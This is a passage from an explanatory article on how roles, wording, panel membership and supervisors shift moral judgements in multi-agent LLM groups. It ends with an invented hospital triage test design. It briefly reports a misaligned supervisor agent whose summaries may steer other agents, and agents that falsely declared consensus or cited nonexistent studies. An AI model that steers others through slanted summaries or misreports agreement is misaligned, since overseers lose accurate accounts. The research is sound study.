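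Some pairs of statements also aren't true opposites. In one pair, the original statement is that people have a duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation, and the inversion is that they have a duty to put their own supply first. Someone who thinks neither is a duty would reject both, scoring 2 on one and 6 on the other without contradicting themselves. A large gap between the two scores is therefore not always a sign of bias.

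### From solo ratings to group ratings

To find out whether solo ratings predicted group ratings, Erisken and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to be higher than another. The table shows the result as the percentage of random pairs, each with one solo and one group rating, in which the rating from the generally higher set is higher. Ties count as half, so 50% means no difference. Each group here consists of six copies of one model.

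| Model | Original statements | Inverted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 53%* | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 50% | 57%* |
| Gemini | 58%* | 52% (*p* = 0.05) |
| GPT | 52% (*p* = 0.07) | 57%* |
| Llama | 50% | 71%* |
| Qwen | 51% | 54%* |

\* *p* below 0.01

Six of the 12 comparisons show a clear difference. Erisken and colleagues put the share at two-thirds, which requires counting the two borderline results as well. Every model shows a clear difference with one wording and a borderline result or none with the other. The researchers would have found that discussion changed the ratings of Claude and Gemini if they had used only the original statements, and the ratings of the other four models if they had used only the inverted ones.

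The largest difference, Llama's 71%, is based on fewer than half of the expected ratings. Ninety statements rated by six agents in 12 runs should give 6,480 ratings, but the test included only 2,729. Llama agents often wrote that the group had already agreed and needed no further discussion, and the researchers excluded such answers. Like the regression of Keshmirian and colleagues, the test also treats ratings from one group as independent, so it overstates the certainty of all these differences.

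Discussion can have an effect even when the result is 50%. If two solo ratings are 3 and 5 and the group ratings are 1 and 7, the test finds no difference, even though the group ratings are far more extreme. Erisken and colleagues saw signs of this in their charts, especially for DeepSeek and Llama. A group can also be predictable when the test finds a clear difference. If every group ended one point above its members' solo average, a designer could predict its answer exactly. The tests show only that solo ratings can't simply stand in for group ratings.

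For the mixed groups, the researchers separated the two kinds of statement and compared each group with the combined solo ratings of the six models.

| Statements | Original | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 76% | 50% |
| Impartial beneficence | 59% | 56% |

The large difference on instrumental harm in the original version disappeared in the inverted one, and the difference on impartial beneficence changed direction. If the researchers calculated the statistic in the usual way, mixed groups were less accepting of harm than their members were alone, but only on the original statements. That is the opposite of the utilitarian boost in groups of identical models, though it fits the fall that Keshmirian and colleagues found in pairs of different models.

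### Agreement under a supervisor

The agents still tended to agree when they could communicate only through a supervisor. To find out why, Erisken and colleagues had a language model label the reasons in each message. One label, "peer pressure", was for agents that changed their position because of what others thought.

| Group | Messages labelled as peer pressure |
|---|---|
| Mixed, no supervisor | 30.7% |
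| Mixed, ordinary supervisor | 28.5% |
| Mixed, misaligned supervisor | 43.9% |
| Identical copies of Gemini | 0.2% |
| Identical copies of Claude | 62.8% |

The ordinary supervisor had little effect on how often agents gave this kind of reason, while the choice of model had a very large one. But the label is an interpretation of what agents wrote, not a measure of why their ratings changed. Its definition includes phrases such as "others make a good point", which could equally describe an agent persuaded by a good argument. The prompt had also invited agents to adopt another agent's answer if its reasons were stronger. Erisken and colleagues list several checks on the labelling but give no rate of agreement with human readers.

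The figure may be higher for the misaligned supervisor simply because more agents changed their answers and had to explain why. None of the paper's statistical tests covers the supervised groups, so it is unclear how far this supervisor moved the ratings.

Obvious deference to the misaligned supervisor stayed at 0.3%, so Erisken and colleagues think the supervisor made agents rely more on one another. But agents learned what the others thought from summaries the supervisor wrote. If it told an agent that a consensus had formed, the agent might appear to yield to the group while actually yielding to the supervisor.

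A published discussion of the food-sharing statement shows how this could happen. Five agents began at 4, the neutral point, and Gemini gave no number. The ordinary supervisor kept telling them that the consensus allowed people to put their own survival first. From the second round the agents settled on 5, slight agreement with a duty to share equally, although their reasons still put a person's own survival first. Anyone who read only the reasons would have expected the ratings to fall. Qwen's first message also repeats Llama's word for word, although the supervisor had passed on only a paraphrase, so the agents may have been less isolated than the design intended.

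The paper also concludes that an ordinary supervisor does not reliably steer a group, because agents under a GPT supervisor did not adopt the mix of moral reasons that GPT agents use among themselves. However, the supervisor's prompt did not tell it to spread GPT's way of reasoning. It was told to produce truthful summaries and a single answer, which it could do without making the agents reason like GPT.

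### Small changes to the driverless-car dilemmas

Changes much smaller than inverting a statement can also affect a model's moral answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study in which single models answered dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked for the better one in a single word.

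Oh and Demberg first found a flaw in the earlier data. In dilemmas about the number of people, "Case 1" was the option that favoured the larger group about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. Oh and Demberg balanced the options and gave 50,000 dilemmas to four models, using 16 versions of the prompt. The table shows how often some of the changes to the prompt altered a model's choice.

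| Change to the original prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two labels change places | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two outcomes change places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The request for one word becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| "Better for you" replaces "better for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

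Random guessing would change half of the choices. Mistral usually kept its choice when the labels changed places but not when the outcomes did, which suggests that it often chose an outcome by its position. Llama 3.1 was the most consistent of the four, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of dilemmas, compared with 1.3% or fewer for the other three.

Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the 11% for Llama 3.1 when the request became a question, but it is less likely to explain the 37% when the labels were swapped.

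Oh and Demberg also tested cases with an obvious answer, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Averaged over the different versions, Llama 3.1 chose correctly in 99% of these cases with the "Case" labels and in 94% with letter labels. So it could follow the task, and its answers became much less stable only when the choice was hard.

The model's strong preferences changed less with rewording than its weak ones. For dilemmas whose options differed in one attribute, the researchers compared the model's answers to the original prompt and two reworded versions. The three answers were not all the same in 16% of choices between humans and animals, 22% of choices between more and fewer people, and 70% of choices between men and women. Random choices would differ 75% of the time, so the model had almost no stable preference about gender. A role could easily appear to change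 such a preference even if it had no effect.

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that current models cannot handle complex moral reasoning is too broad for today's models, because they tested models from 2023 and 2024 and required one-word answers. Verdicts were still sensitive to wording in later work, though. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) used everyday conflicts from Reddit and varied where the instructions were placed and whether the model gave its verdict in a fixed format. Verdicts agreed across the structured formats in 67.6% of cases, compared with about 28% expected by chance, but only 35.7% stayed the same when an unstructured prompt was included. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed when the story was told from another point of view.

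### Comparing a role with a rewording

If a new label can change a fifth of a model's choices, a designer needs to know whether a role changes more than that. A role might also change how agents respond to the wording of a question without changing their moral views. For example, a supervisor that urges agents to agree with each other might also make them more inclined to agree with the statement they are judging.

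In the notation used above, suppose a role changes an agent's view by Δ*t* and its leaning towards agreement by Δ*a*. The observed change is then Δ*t* + Δ*a* for the original statement and Δ*t* − Δ*a* for the inverted one. Averaging the two leaves Δ*t*, the change the designer wants to measure.

In this invented example, a group rates the statement that a doctor may tell a patient's wife about the patient's infection, then rates its double inversion. For both, a higher rating means more support for disclosure.

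| Group | Original | Inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a supervisor | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| With a supervisor who favours disclosure | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

A designer who used only the original statement would see the rating rise by one point with a supervisor, enough to turn disapproval into approval. Rewording the statement changes the rating by the same amount even without a supervisor. Using both versions reduces the supervisor's measured effect on the group's view to 0.1 points.

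None of the experiments described so far compares a role with a rewording in this way. Erisken and colleagues came closest, running mixed groups with and without a GPT supervisor on both versions of the statements. But they did not test whether the supervisor's effect was larger than the effect of inverting the statements, or whether it held in both versions. Even that test would not isolate the effect of the supervisor's role, because the supervised agents also lost access to the shared discussion. The researchers also gave agents personas and report only small changes in the ratings, without figures. Oh and Demberg, as well as van Nuenen, measured the effect of wording on models without assigned roles or group discussion.

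## A simulated ethics panel on scarce ventilators

A designer can also steer a group by choosing which viewpoints take part, without changing the instructions of the agents that stay. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) tested this on the question of who should get a ventilator when there are too few, as in the Covid pandemic. His system, ADEPT, runs a debate between six agents, each representing an ethical theory or people with a stake in the decision. He ran two debates that differed in two of the six agents. The same policy won both times, but with different supporters and for different reasons.

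### Six agents and four policies

Zohny calls the agents personas, although most are defined by a moral theory or a position in the health system, not by personal traits. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the project, he explains that each agent has a text file with its moral commitments, its preferred questions and a reading list. Users can edit these files.

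Four agents took part in both debates: an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate, a consequentialist, who judges policies by their outcomes, and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. The other two in the first debate were a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whose theory centres on relationships and dependence. A Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser replaced them in the second.

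The agents gave opening statements, answered one another and then voted by secret ballot. ADEPT stores every prompt, reply and vote.

| Policy | Who gets a ventilator | Can staff take it away for another patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | Those most likely to survive, with a new assessment every 48 hours | Yes, if the patient's outlook becomes much worse |
| 2. Lottery for ties | Those with the best prognosis; a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and health-service staff decides ties | Not stated |
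| 3. One-shot allocation | Those with the best prognosis at the time | No, though treatment can end if it becomes futile |
| 4. Essential workers | As in policy 1, with extra points for essential workers | Yes |

All four policies rank patients by prognosis. The agents could not vote to treat people in order of arrival or to hold a lottery among everyone who needs a ventilator, so whoever wrote the list had decided part of the question before the debate began.

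### Two majorities for one policy

Policy 2 won by four votes to two in both debates.

| Agent | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Disability-rights advocate | 2 | 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | 2 | Absent |
| Care ethicist | 2 | Absent |
| Legal adviser | Absent | 2 |
| Kantian deontologist | Absent | 3 |

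Zohny writes in his abstract that four continuing agents changed their final positions, but the published votes show that only three did. The disability-rights advocate voted for policy 2 both times.

In the first debate, the disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient, and warned of hidden bias in the prognosis scores. The Catholic bioethicist thought withdrawal came too close to intentional killing. The nurse and the consequentialist replied that policy 1 would save more lives and that safeguards could make it humane.

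The legal adviser turned the second debate to the law by arguing that policies 1 and 4 might breach UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The consequentialist now counted lawsuits, lost public trust and the distress of staff who had to withdraw ventilators among the bad consequences, and voted for policy 2. The nurse also voted for policy 2, which Zohny attributes to the legal adviser's warning. The Kantian and the virtue ethicist chose policy 3 because they held that removing a ventilator for someone else's benefit is contrary to duty and good character.

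Both panels chose the same policy, though with different votes and reasons. Zohny nevertheless concludes that a panel's moral perspectives can materially change the outcome even when the factual inputs stay the same. The two panels' inputs also differed slightly, because the legal adviser introduced claims about the law. Zohny reports that the agents sometimes cited nonexistent studies and got figures wrong. If the legal adviser was also wrong, a factual error may explain how the nurse and the consequentialist voted.

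It's also unclear what the two majorities agreed to. Zohny describes the winning policy as a weighted lottery that avoids withdrawing ventilators for reallocation, but as worded, the lottery only breaks ties. If a hospital scored patients in whole percentages, someone with a 61% chance of survival would always come before someone with a 60% chance, and any bias in the scores would remain. The wording also doesn't mention withdrawal, so agents that chose policy 2 to prevent it were assuming a ban that isn't in the text. A hospital that adopted the policy would still have to decide what to do when a patient on a ventilator deteriorates and a healthier patient arrives.

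### Overturning a vote without persuading anyone

Replacing two members changes the vote count even if the other four vote as before. The middle row of this table combines the newcomers' actual votes with the votes that the four remaining agents cast in the first debate.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First debate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| New members, other votes unchanged | 2 | 3 | 1 |
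| Second debate | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The replacement alone would have left policy 2 with one fewer vote, still the most of any policy but no longer a majority. The rest of the difference comes from the agents that stayed on the panel, among whom policy 2 gained the nurse and the consequentialist and lost the virtue ethicist.

Different newcomers could have changed the winner, because both agents that left had voted for policy 2. Without their votes, policies 1 and 2 were tied at two votes each.

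| Newcomers vote for | Result if nobody else changes |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Policy 2 wins, 4–2 |
| 2 and 3 | Policy 2 wins, 3–2–1 |
| 1 and 2 | Tie between policies 1 and 2, 3–3 |
| 3 and 3 | Three-way tie, 2–2–2 |
| 1 and 3 | Policy 1 wins, 3–2–1 |
| 1 and 1 | Policy 1 wins, 4–2 |

A designer who wanted policy 1 to win could therefore have replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with, say, a second consequentialist and a hospital manager who favoured reassessment. Replacing the nurse and the consequentialist could not have defeated policy 2, because its four supporters would have remained on the panel.

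If the remaining members don't change their votes, each replacement can reduce a policy's lead over a rival by at most two votes, because the leader can lose one and the rival can gain one. Replacing *r* members can overturn a lead smaller than 2*r* and tie a lead of exactly 2*r*, provided that enough of those replaced supported the leader. With two replacements in a group of six, a 4–2 result can flip and a 5–1 result can become a tie, but a policy that had unanimous support still wins.

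### A different vote is not always a changed mind

The nurse in the second debate was a new run of the model, with the same instructions but different colleagues. Zohny writes on the Uehiro Oxford Institute blog that the nurse "flipped" its vote, but this run had never voted for policy 1. ADEPT holds only one ballot, at the end of the debate, so we can't tell whether the nurse's colleagues persuaded it or it had preferred policy 2 from its opening statement onwards.

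The consequentialist's reasons also suggest that it kept its moral theory. It still judged the policies by their outcomes, but it had more harms to consider. An agent can change its vote in this way and stay in its role, which agents in some other experiments failed to do. The virtue ethicist's change is harder to interpret. The Kantian's argument may have caused it, or the agent may have responded differently to the same list of policies on a second run.

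Even a vote that changes during a debate may be a poor guide to what people would do. *America in One Room*, a deliberation event in the United States, recorded participants' opinions before and after. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used its data to build 526 personas, gave them the same interventions as the human participants and compared the changes on 72 questions. None of the five models reproduced the changes in people's opinions. A simulated nurse's response to a legal warning is therefore weak evidence of how real nurses would respond.

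### Two debates, one run each

Zohny's comparison rests on one debate per panel. The first panel might have voted differently if he had simply run it again.

How much this matters depends on how consistently each agent votes. Suppose that, with no change of members, each of the four continuing agents would vote for its usual policy in 70% of runs and for one other policy in 30%. A given agent's vote would then differ between two runs with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If the agents varied independently, at least three of the four would differ in about 20% of comparisons. With a 90–10 split, the figure falls to 2%. Agents in one debate read the same arguments, so their votes probably vary together, which would make several changes at once more common. Two debates are too few to tell which case is closer to the truth.

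Other groups of agents have been rather unsteady. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had five agents discuss three-option policy questions for 20 rounds. On a commercial service, repeated runs drifted apart even at temperature 0, where many users expect nearly identical answers. When all the agents used the same model to discuss a health question, the published growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 from round 3 to round 20 without roles, and about 2.5 with them. On their own machine, the researchers could make repeated runs identical, but rewording a question without changing its meaning still often changed the decision. ADEPT's debates are much shorter, which leaves less time for such drift.

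Changing a single word can change the final decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, interfered with a model's internal calculations at points where two words were almost equally likely. They then let the discussion continue from 15 of the altered messages, and three of these continuations ended in a different final decision. Because they had selected these cases, the result doesn't show how often this happens.

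A change of role can still have an effect much larger than this variation. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a spine-surgery department of seven agents and gave it 20 published cases. They used the same reports on each patient in every run and changed only the prompts of the chair, which alone makes the decision, and its deputy. They wrote two versions of each persona, one as rules of conduct and the other as personality traits alone. They ran each case three times without a persona, three times with each set of rules and twice with each set of traits. Without a persona, all three runs agreed in only half of the cases. For one 75-year-old man, the chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and further tests in the third.

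| Chair's persona | Chose to operate now (rules of conduct) | Chose to operate now (traits only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

The effects of the autocratic and avoidant personas were far too large and consistent across cases to be chance, but the consultative persona's could be. Some of the rules nearly dictated the answer, such as the instruction for the avoidant chair to prefer not operating. The personas with traits alone didn't mention treatment, yet they still produced more than half of each large effect. The personas mostly affected the timing of surgery, since even the avoidant chair with rules planned it in 88% of runs.

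These were clinical decisions more than moral ones, and the chair held all the power. In ADEPT, each agent has one vote in six and can gain more influence only by persuading others. The surgical department shows how a designer can change a group's decision through one member, whether or not the others agree.

### Who chooses the members

Zohny says that ADEPT is meant to be a laboratory for moral reasoning, not to give the right answer. It is supposed to show where values conflict and which arguments make a difference. A hospital ethics committee can't easily repeat a meeting with two members replaced, and outsiders rarely see the arguments it rejected. With ADEPT, a committee could run several simulated panels before it meets and look for objections it had missed.

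Most of the doubts about the votes do not undermine this use. One debate is enough to raise the possibility that withdrawing ventilators is unlawful, which a lawyer can then check, although it would take many debates to learn how often that argument decides the vote. Zohny would like to connect the agents to legal databases and web search, let them amend the policies, and let a human clinician or ethicist join in.

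Treating the vote as a recommendation is risky because whoever chooses the members may be choosing the result. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, a study of 20 models, Wu (2026) found that the ideology assigned to simulated jurors strongly shaped how severely they judged criminal cases. Someone who knows this can choose panel members to favour the result they want. Zohny acknowledges that the choice of personas "drives everything", and that without an Indigenous health advocate, for instance, some injustices might never come up.

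Courts with human jurors have a partial remedy. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) describes how jury selection in the United States starts with a random group of eligible citizens, from which each side can strike some. Legal scholars have also proposed letting each side choose some jurors. The paper's goal is to find procedures that guarantee each side seats in proportion to the number of jurors in the pool who suit it. A panel of ethical theories has no comparable pool, because there is no agreed list of theories to draw from at random and no obvious way to decide how many seats each theory should get.

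Choosing a theory doesn't settle what its representative will argue, either. In pilot sessions for *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a discussion tool for students, a bare instruction to "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague answers. The developers made the deontologist a philosophy student who often stresses worst-case scenarios. That gives the agent more to say, but many deontologists don't reason from worst cases. Zohny suggests peer review to check whether personas represent their views fairly. Peer review could improve an agent's arguments, but it wouldn't give the agent a mandate to speak for nurses or disabled people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) argues against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

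A different voting rule would reduce the power of a small majority. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an "automated moral parliament", in which AI delegates for different moral theories debate and then vote, and each policy's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A policy with four of six votes would have a two-thirds chance instead of winning outright, so replacing two members could shift the odds but would seldom settle the outcome. The rule would also give weight to the minority votes, which differed between Zohny's panels. Policy 2 would have a two-thirds chance in both. In the first debate, the remaining third would go to policy 1, which allows staff to withdraw a ventilator for another patient. In the second, it would go to policy 3, which forbids this.

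## How to test whether a role or prompt steers a group

The ventilator debates ran once for each panel, and the panels differed in two members at a time. A hospital that wants to know what one role does needs to run each panel more than once and compare panels that differ only in that role.

Suppose a hospital uses three agents to advise on triage, the choice of whom to treat first when staff or equipment run short. The hospital worries that the panel is too ready to sacrifice individuals, so it considers making one agent a patient's advocate, who speaks for whoever stands to lose from a decision. The test below and its results are invented, but researchers have used most of the test's parts.

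In one of its dilemmas, surgeons are halfway through a long operation when the victims of a bus crash arrive. If the surgeons stop, their patient will die, but they can save three others. Each agent rates stopping from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

### The comparison groups

The hospital gives the role to one of the three existing agents so the panel stays the same size. It then runs every dilemma in four conditions.

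| Condition | What happens | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | Three agents rate the dilemma without any contact | The members would have given this verdict alone, or by voting |
| Panel without roles | Three agents discuss it, then rate it privately | Discussion alone caused the change |
| Panel with a minute-taker | The same, but one agent has a role with no moral content | Any extra instruction of that length would have done the same |
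| Panel with an advocate | The same, but one agent is the patient's advocate | |

The independent answers serve as two controls. The individual answers show how agents judge alone, and the majority answer shows how a panel would vote without discussion. The hospital could also add self-debate to control for longer reflection.

The minute-taker's prompt is as long as the advocate's, so the main comparison is between these two panels. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) describes a similar control for financial agents. Some agents received their instructions again at every step, some received regulatory boilerplate of the same length, and some received nothing more. The estimated probability that an agent showed its intended persona was 87.3% with repeated instructions, 62.7% with boilerplate and 66.5% with neither. Extra text alone did not help, so the content of the instructions mattered.

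Replacement text can still have its own effects. *PsyAgent* (2026) includes a control of matched length but warns that the substituted text may introduce contradictory cues. For instance, a minute-taker told to keep the discussion brief might cut off objections, while one told to write drug names in full is less likely to affect the verdict. The hospital could also try a second kind of control, from *Scientific Agents* (2026), which compares a professional role with one of almost the same length from an unrelated field.

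### Separating the vote from the discussion

As with the driverless-car dilemmas, a majority vote can change the result even without discussion. Suppose each agent alone approves of stopping the operation in 20% of runs. If the agents answer independently, the probability that at least two of three approve is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Majority voting has cut approval from 20% to about 10%. A hospital that compared the panel only with solo agents would wrongly attribute that drop to the discussion.

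Two studies that used questions with correct answers show why the hospital can't assume that either voting or discussion mostly determines a group's answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave seven sets of questions to groups of five identical agents and compared a vote on their first answers with several forms of debate. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Agents had to identify each character's type, and the researchers recorded the group's majority answer before and after debate.

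| Task | Average agent, before debate | Vote before debate | Group answer after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven question sets, Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 77% | 66–74% |
| Seven question sets, Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 72% | 57–70% |
| Puzzles with four characters | 35% | 17% | 69% |
| Puzzles with eight characters | 23% | 3% | 36% |

On average, debate did not improve on the vote in the first study, but it improved on it a great deal in the second. One likely reason is that most of the puzzle teams mixed strong and weak models. Two weak agents can outvote a strong one at the start, then learn from its reasoning. The agents also went through the puzzle one character at a time. This might have helped even an agent working alone, but Wu and colleagues did not test that.

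Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for their own result. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, and each answer it reads adds one to the matching count. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 60%. It reads an answer from an agent with the same belief. With probability 0.6 that answer is right and the belief rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it is wrong and the belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is

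0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where it started. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is called a *martingale*. Individual debates may go well or badly, but on average nothing improves.

In the model, a message counts only as a vote, and the argument in it has no effect. If the model held for moral ratings, identical agents would keep the same average willingness to sacrifice someone however long they talked. Keshmirian and colleagues found that this willingness rose in groups of identical agents, which suggests that the model doesn't hold for moral ratings. An advocate also breaks the model's main condition, which is that each agent listens to agents who, on average, share its view.

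In its own test, the hospital separates the two effects by asking every panel member for a private rating before and after the discussion. These are the invented averages for the dilemmas that involve a sacrifice.

| Condition | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 3.0 | |
| Panel without roles | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Panel with a minute-taker | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Panel with an advocate | 2.5 | 2.6 |

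After discussion, the panel with an advocate is 0.9 points less willing to sacrifice someone than the panel with a minute-taker. Of that difference, 0.5 existed before anyone spoke, because the advocate's own low rating counts towards the average, and the discussion added the other 0.4. The hospital should also look separately at the ratings of the two agents without a role. Beside a minute-taker, they end at 3.5. The other panel's average of 2.6 could mean that they end at 3.0 and the advocate at 1.8, so the advocate's role has changed their ratings too. It could also mean that they end at 3.4 and the advocate at 1.0, in which case the average is lower mostly because of the advocate's own rating.

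The ratings before discussion can't replace the independent answers, because a prompt that announces a debate may itself change a verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares first-round verdicts with solo verdicts on 1,000 everyday dilemmas. The two sets were similar for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but differed for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the Gemini agents had not yet read any other agent's answer.

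### Counting the runs

The hospital chooses 40 dilemmas, 3 models, 4 conditions, 3 wordings and 3 speaking orders. Every combination runs once, which makes

40 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 runs

The hospital uses three wordings because a single one can mislead badly. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem in several ways. It answered yes 14% of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. Most of the other replies to the first question were refusals or gave no clear answer. The hospital should count refusals as a separate result instead of discarding them. One of its three wordings should also ask the question the opposite way round.

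The agent with the role speaks first in one order, second in another and last in the third, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that later positions had more influence on reasoning tasks. In the panel without roles, the agents are identical, so the three orders are three repeats of the same test.

The hospital can use those repeats to check its method. The true difference between repeats is zero, so the measured difference should be close to zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. He ran it on 40 versions of two models, and in 2 of them the 95% interval for one measure excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce.

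The hospital should also interleave runs of the different conditions instead of finishing one condition before starting the next. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%, although the model's version had not changed. If the hospital tested the panel without an advocate on the first date and with one on the second, a drop like this would look like an effect of the role.

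### Why more dilemmas help more than more runs

The role will probably affect judgements on some dilemmas more than on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The hospital likewise wants to know about cases its panel hasn't seen yet, so the number of dilemmas it tests limits what it can conclude.

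For each dilemma, it subtracts the average rating of the panel with a minute-taker from that of the panel with an advocate. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point across 40 dilemmas, the 95% interval around their average is

±1.96 × 1 / √40 = ±0.31

With 160 dilemmas it is ±0.15. Halving the interval takes four times as many dilemmas.

Repeating the same dilemmas helps much less. Let *n* be the number of dilemmas and *K* the number of paired runs for each. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the role's true effect across dilemmas, and *σ* the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs of one dilemma. If those runs vary independently, the interval is

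±1.96 × √[(*τ*² + *σ*²/*K*) / *n*]

Adding runs reduces only the *σ*²/*K* term. In the hospital's test, *K* is 27 (every combination of three models, three wordings and three orders). With *σ* = 2 and *τ* = 0.92, the standard deviation of the averaged differences is almost exactly 1.

| Design | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dilemmas, 27 runs per condition | 4,320 | ±0.31 |
| 40 dilemmas, 270 runs per condition | 43,200 | ±0.29 |
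| 160 dilemmas, 27 runs per condition | 17,280 | ±0.15 |

Treating all 1,080 paired differences in the first design as independent would give an interval of ±0.13, less than half as wide as it should be. Miller found errors of this kind in practice. On one reading test, the standard error tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage.

The dilemmas also have to differ from one another. The hospital would learn little about judgements on transplants or quarantine from forty versions of the bus crash with different numbers of victims. Three models are also too few to represent models in general, so the hospital should report each model's results separately.

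### What counts as success, no effect and harm

The hospital has to set its rules before the first run, because someone who has seen the results can usually find a wording or a model that favours the role. It decides that a change of less than half a point doesn't matter. It also adds 40 control cases in which the advocate should change nothing, which requires another 4,320 runs. In one control case, the agents rate a decision to treat a patient with a heart attack before one with a sprained wrist. An advocate for whoever stands to lose might argue for the patient with the sprained wrist.

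| 95% interval for the change in rating | Dilemmas with a sacrifice | Control cases |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below −0.5 | Success | Harm |
| Entirely between −0.5 and +0.5 | No effect that matters | No harm on average |
| Entirely above +0.5 | Harm | Harm |
| Anything else | Undecided | Undecided |

The invented fall of 0.9 points has an interval from −1.21 to −0.59, so it counts as a success. A fall of 0.6 points would have an interval from −0.91 to −0.29. The role would clearly have had an effect, but that effect might be too small to matter, and the hospital would need to test more dilemmas to find out.

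A role can have a good average effect and still steer unreliably. Falls of 2.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points in the three models also average 0.9, but the role would work in only one of them. The hospital should require a fall of at least half a point in every model, and some fall under every wording and speaking order.

Averages can also hide harm in the control cases if the advocate raises some ratings and lowers others. In *FinPersona-Bench*, repeated instructions moved different personas in opposite directions, so the pooled comparison with boilerplate found no significant difference (*p* = 0.72), although the effects on individual personas were large. The hospital should therefore also count the control cases in which the majority verdict changes, and compare that count with the number that change between two runs of the panel without roles. It can name some cases beforehand, such as the heart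 attack, in which a single reversal would rule out the role.

### Scoring reasons and missed considerations

Suppose the file on the bus crash mentions, among shift times and room numbers, that a hospital ten minutes away has a free operating theatre. A panel that overlooks this will debate a sacrifice that may be unnecessary. You couldn't detect the mistake from the panel's rating, whether it was 2 or 6.

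In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) scored moral answers on five points: which relevant features they identified, how they weighted them, what reasons they gave, how well they combined these into a judgement, and whether they noticed missing information. On standard dilemmas, which present the relevant facts neatly, people rated six models' answers at least as good as those of non-experts. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. These models are now old, but the finding is a reason to write dilemmas that resemble real case files.

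The reasons a model gives can also change while its verdict stays the same. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five recent models with their reasoning mode on and off. Switching it on changed the yes-or-no verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. The ethical theory the model named as the basis for its verdict changed in 9% to 19%.

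The hospital could list six relevant considerations for each dilemma before the test and count how many the panel raises, whichever agent raises them. If adding an advocate increases the average from three to five, the hospital may want to keep the advocate even if the ratings stay the same. But if the ratings fall because the panel stops mentioning the three crash victims, the advocate has made the discussion worse, even though the change in ratings counts as a success.

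With thousands of transcripts, a language model will probably have to do most of the scoring. The hospital should hide the agents' roles from the model, have people check a sample of its scores, and use more than one scoring model and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in two applications the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored such choices, so correct intervals would have been about two to three times as wide.

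### Testing again when the model changes

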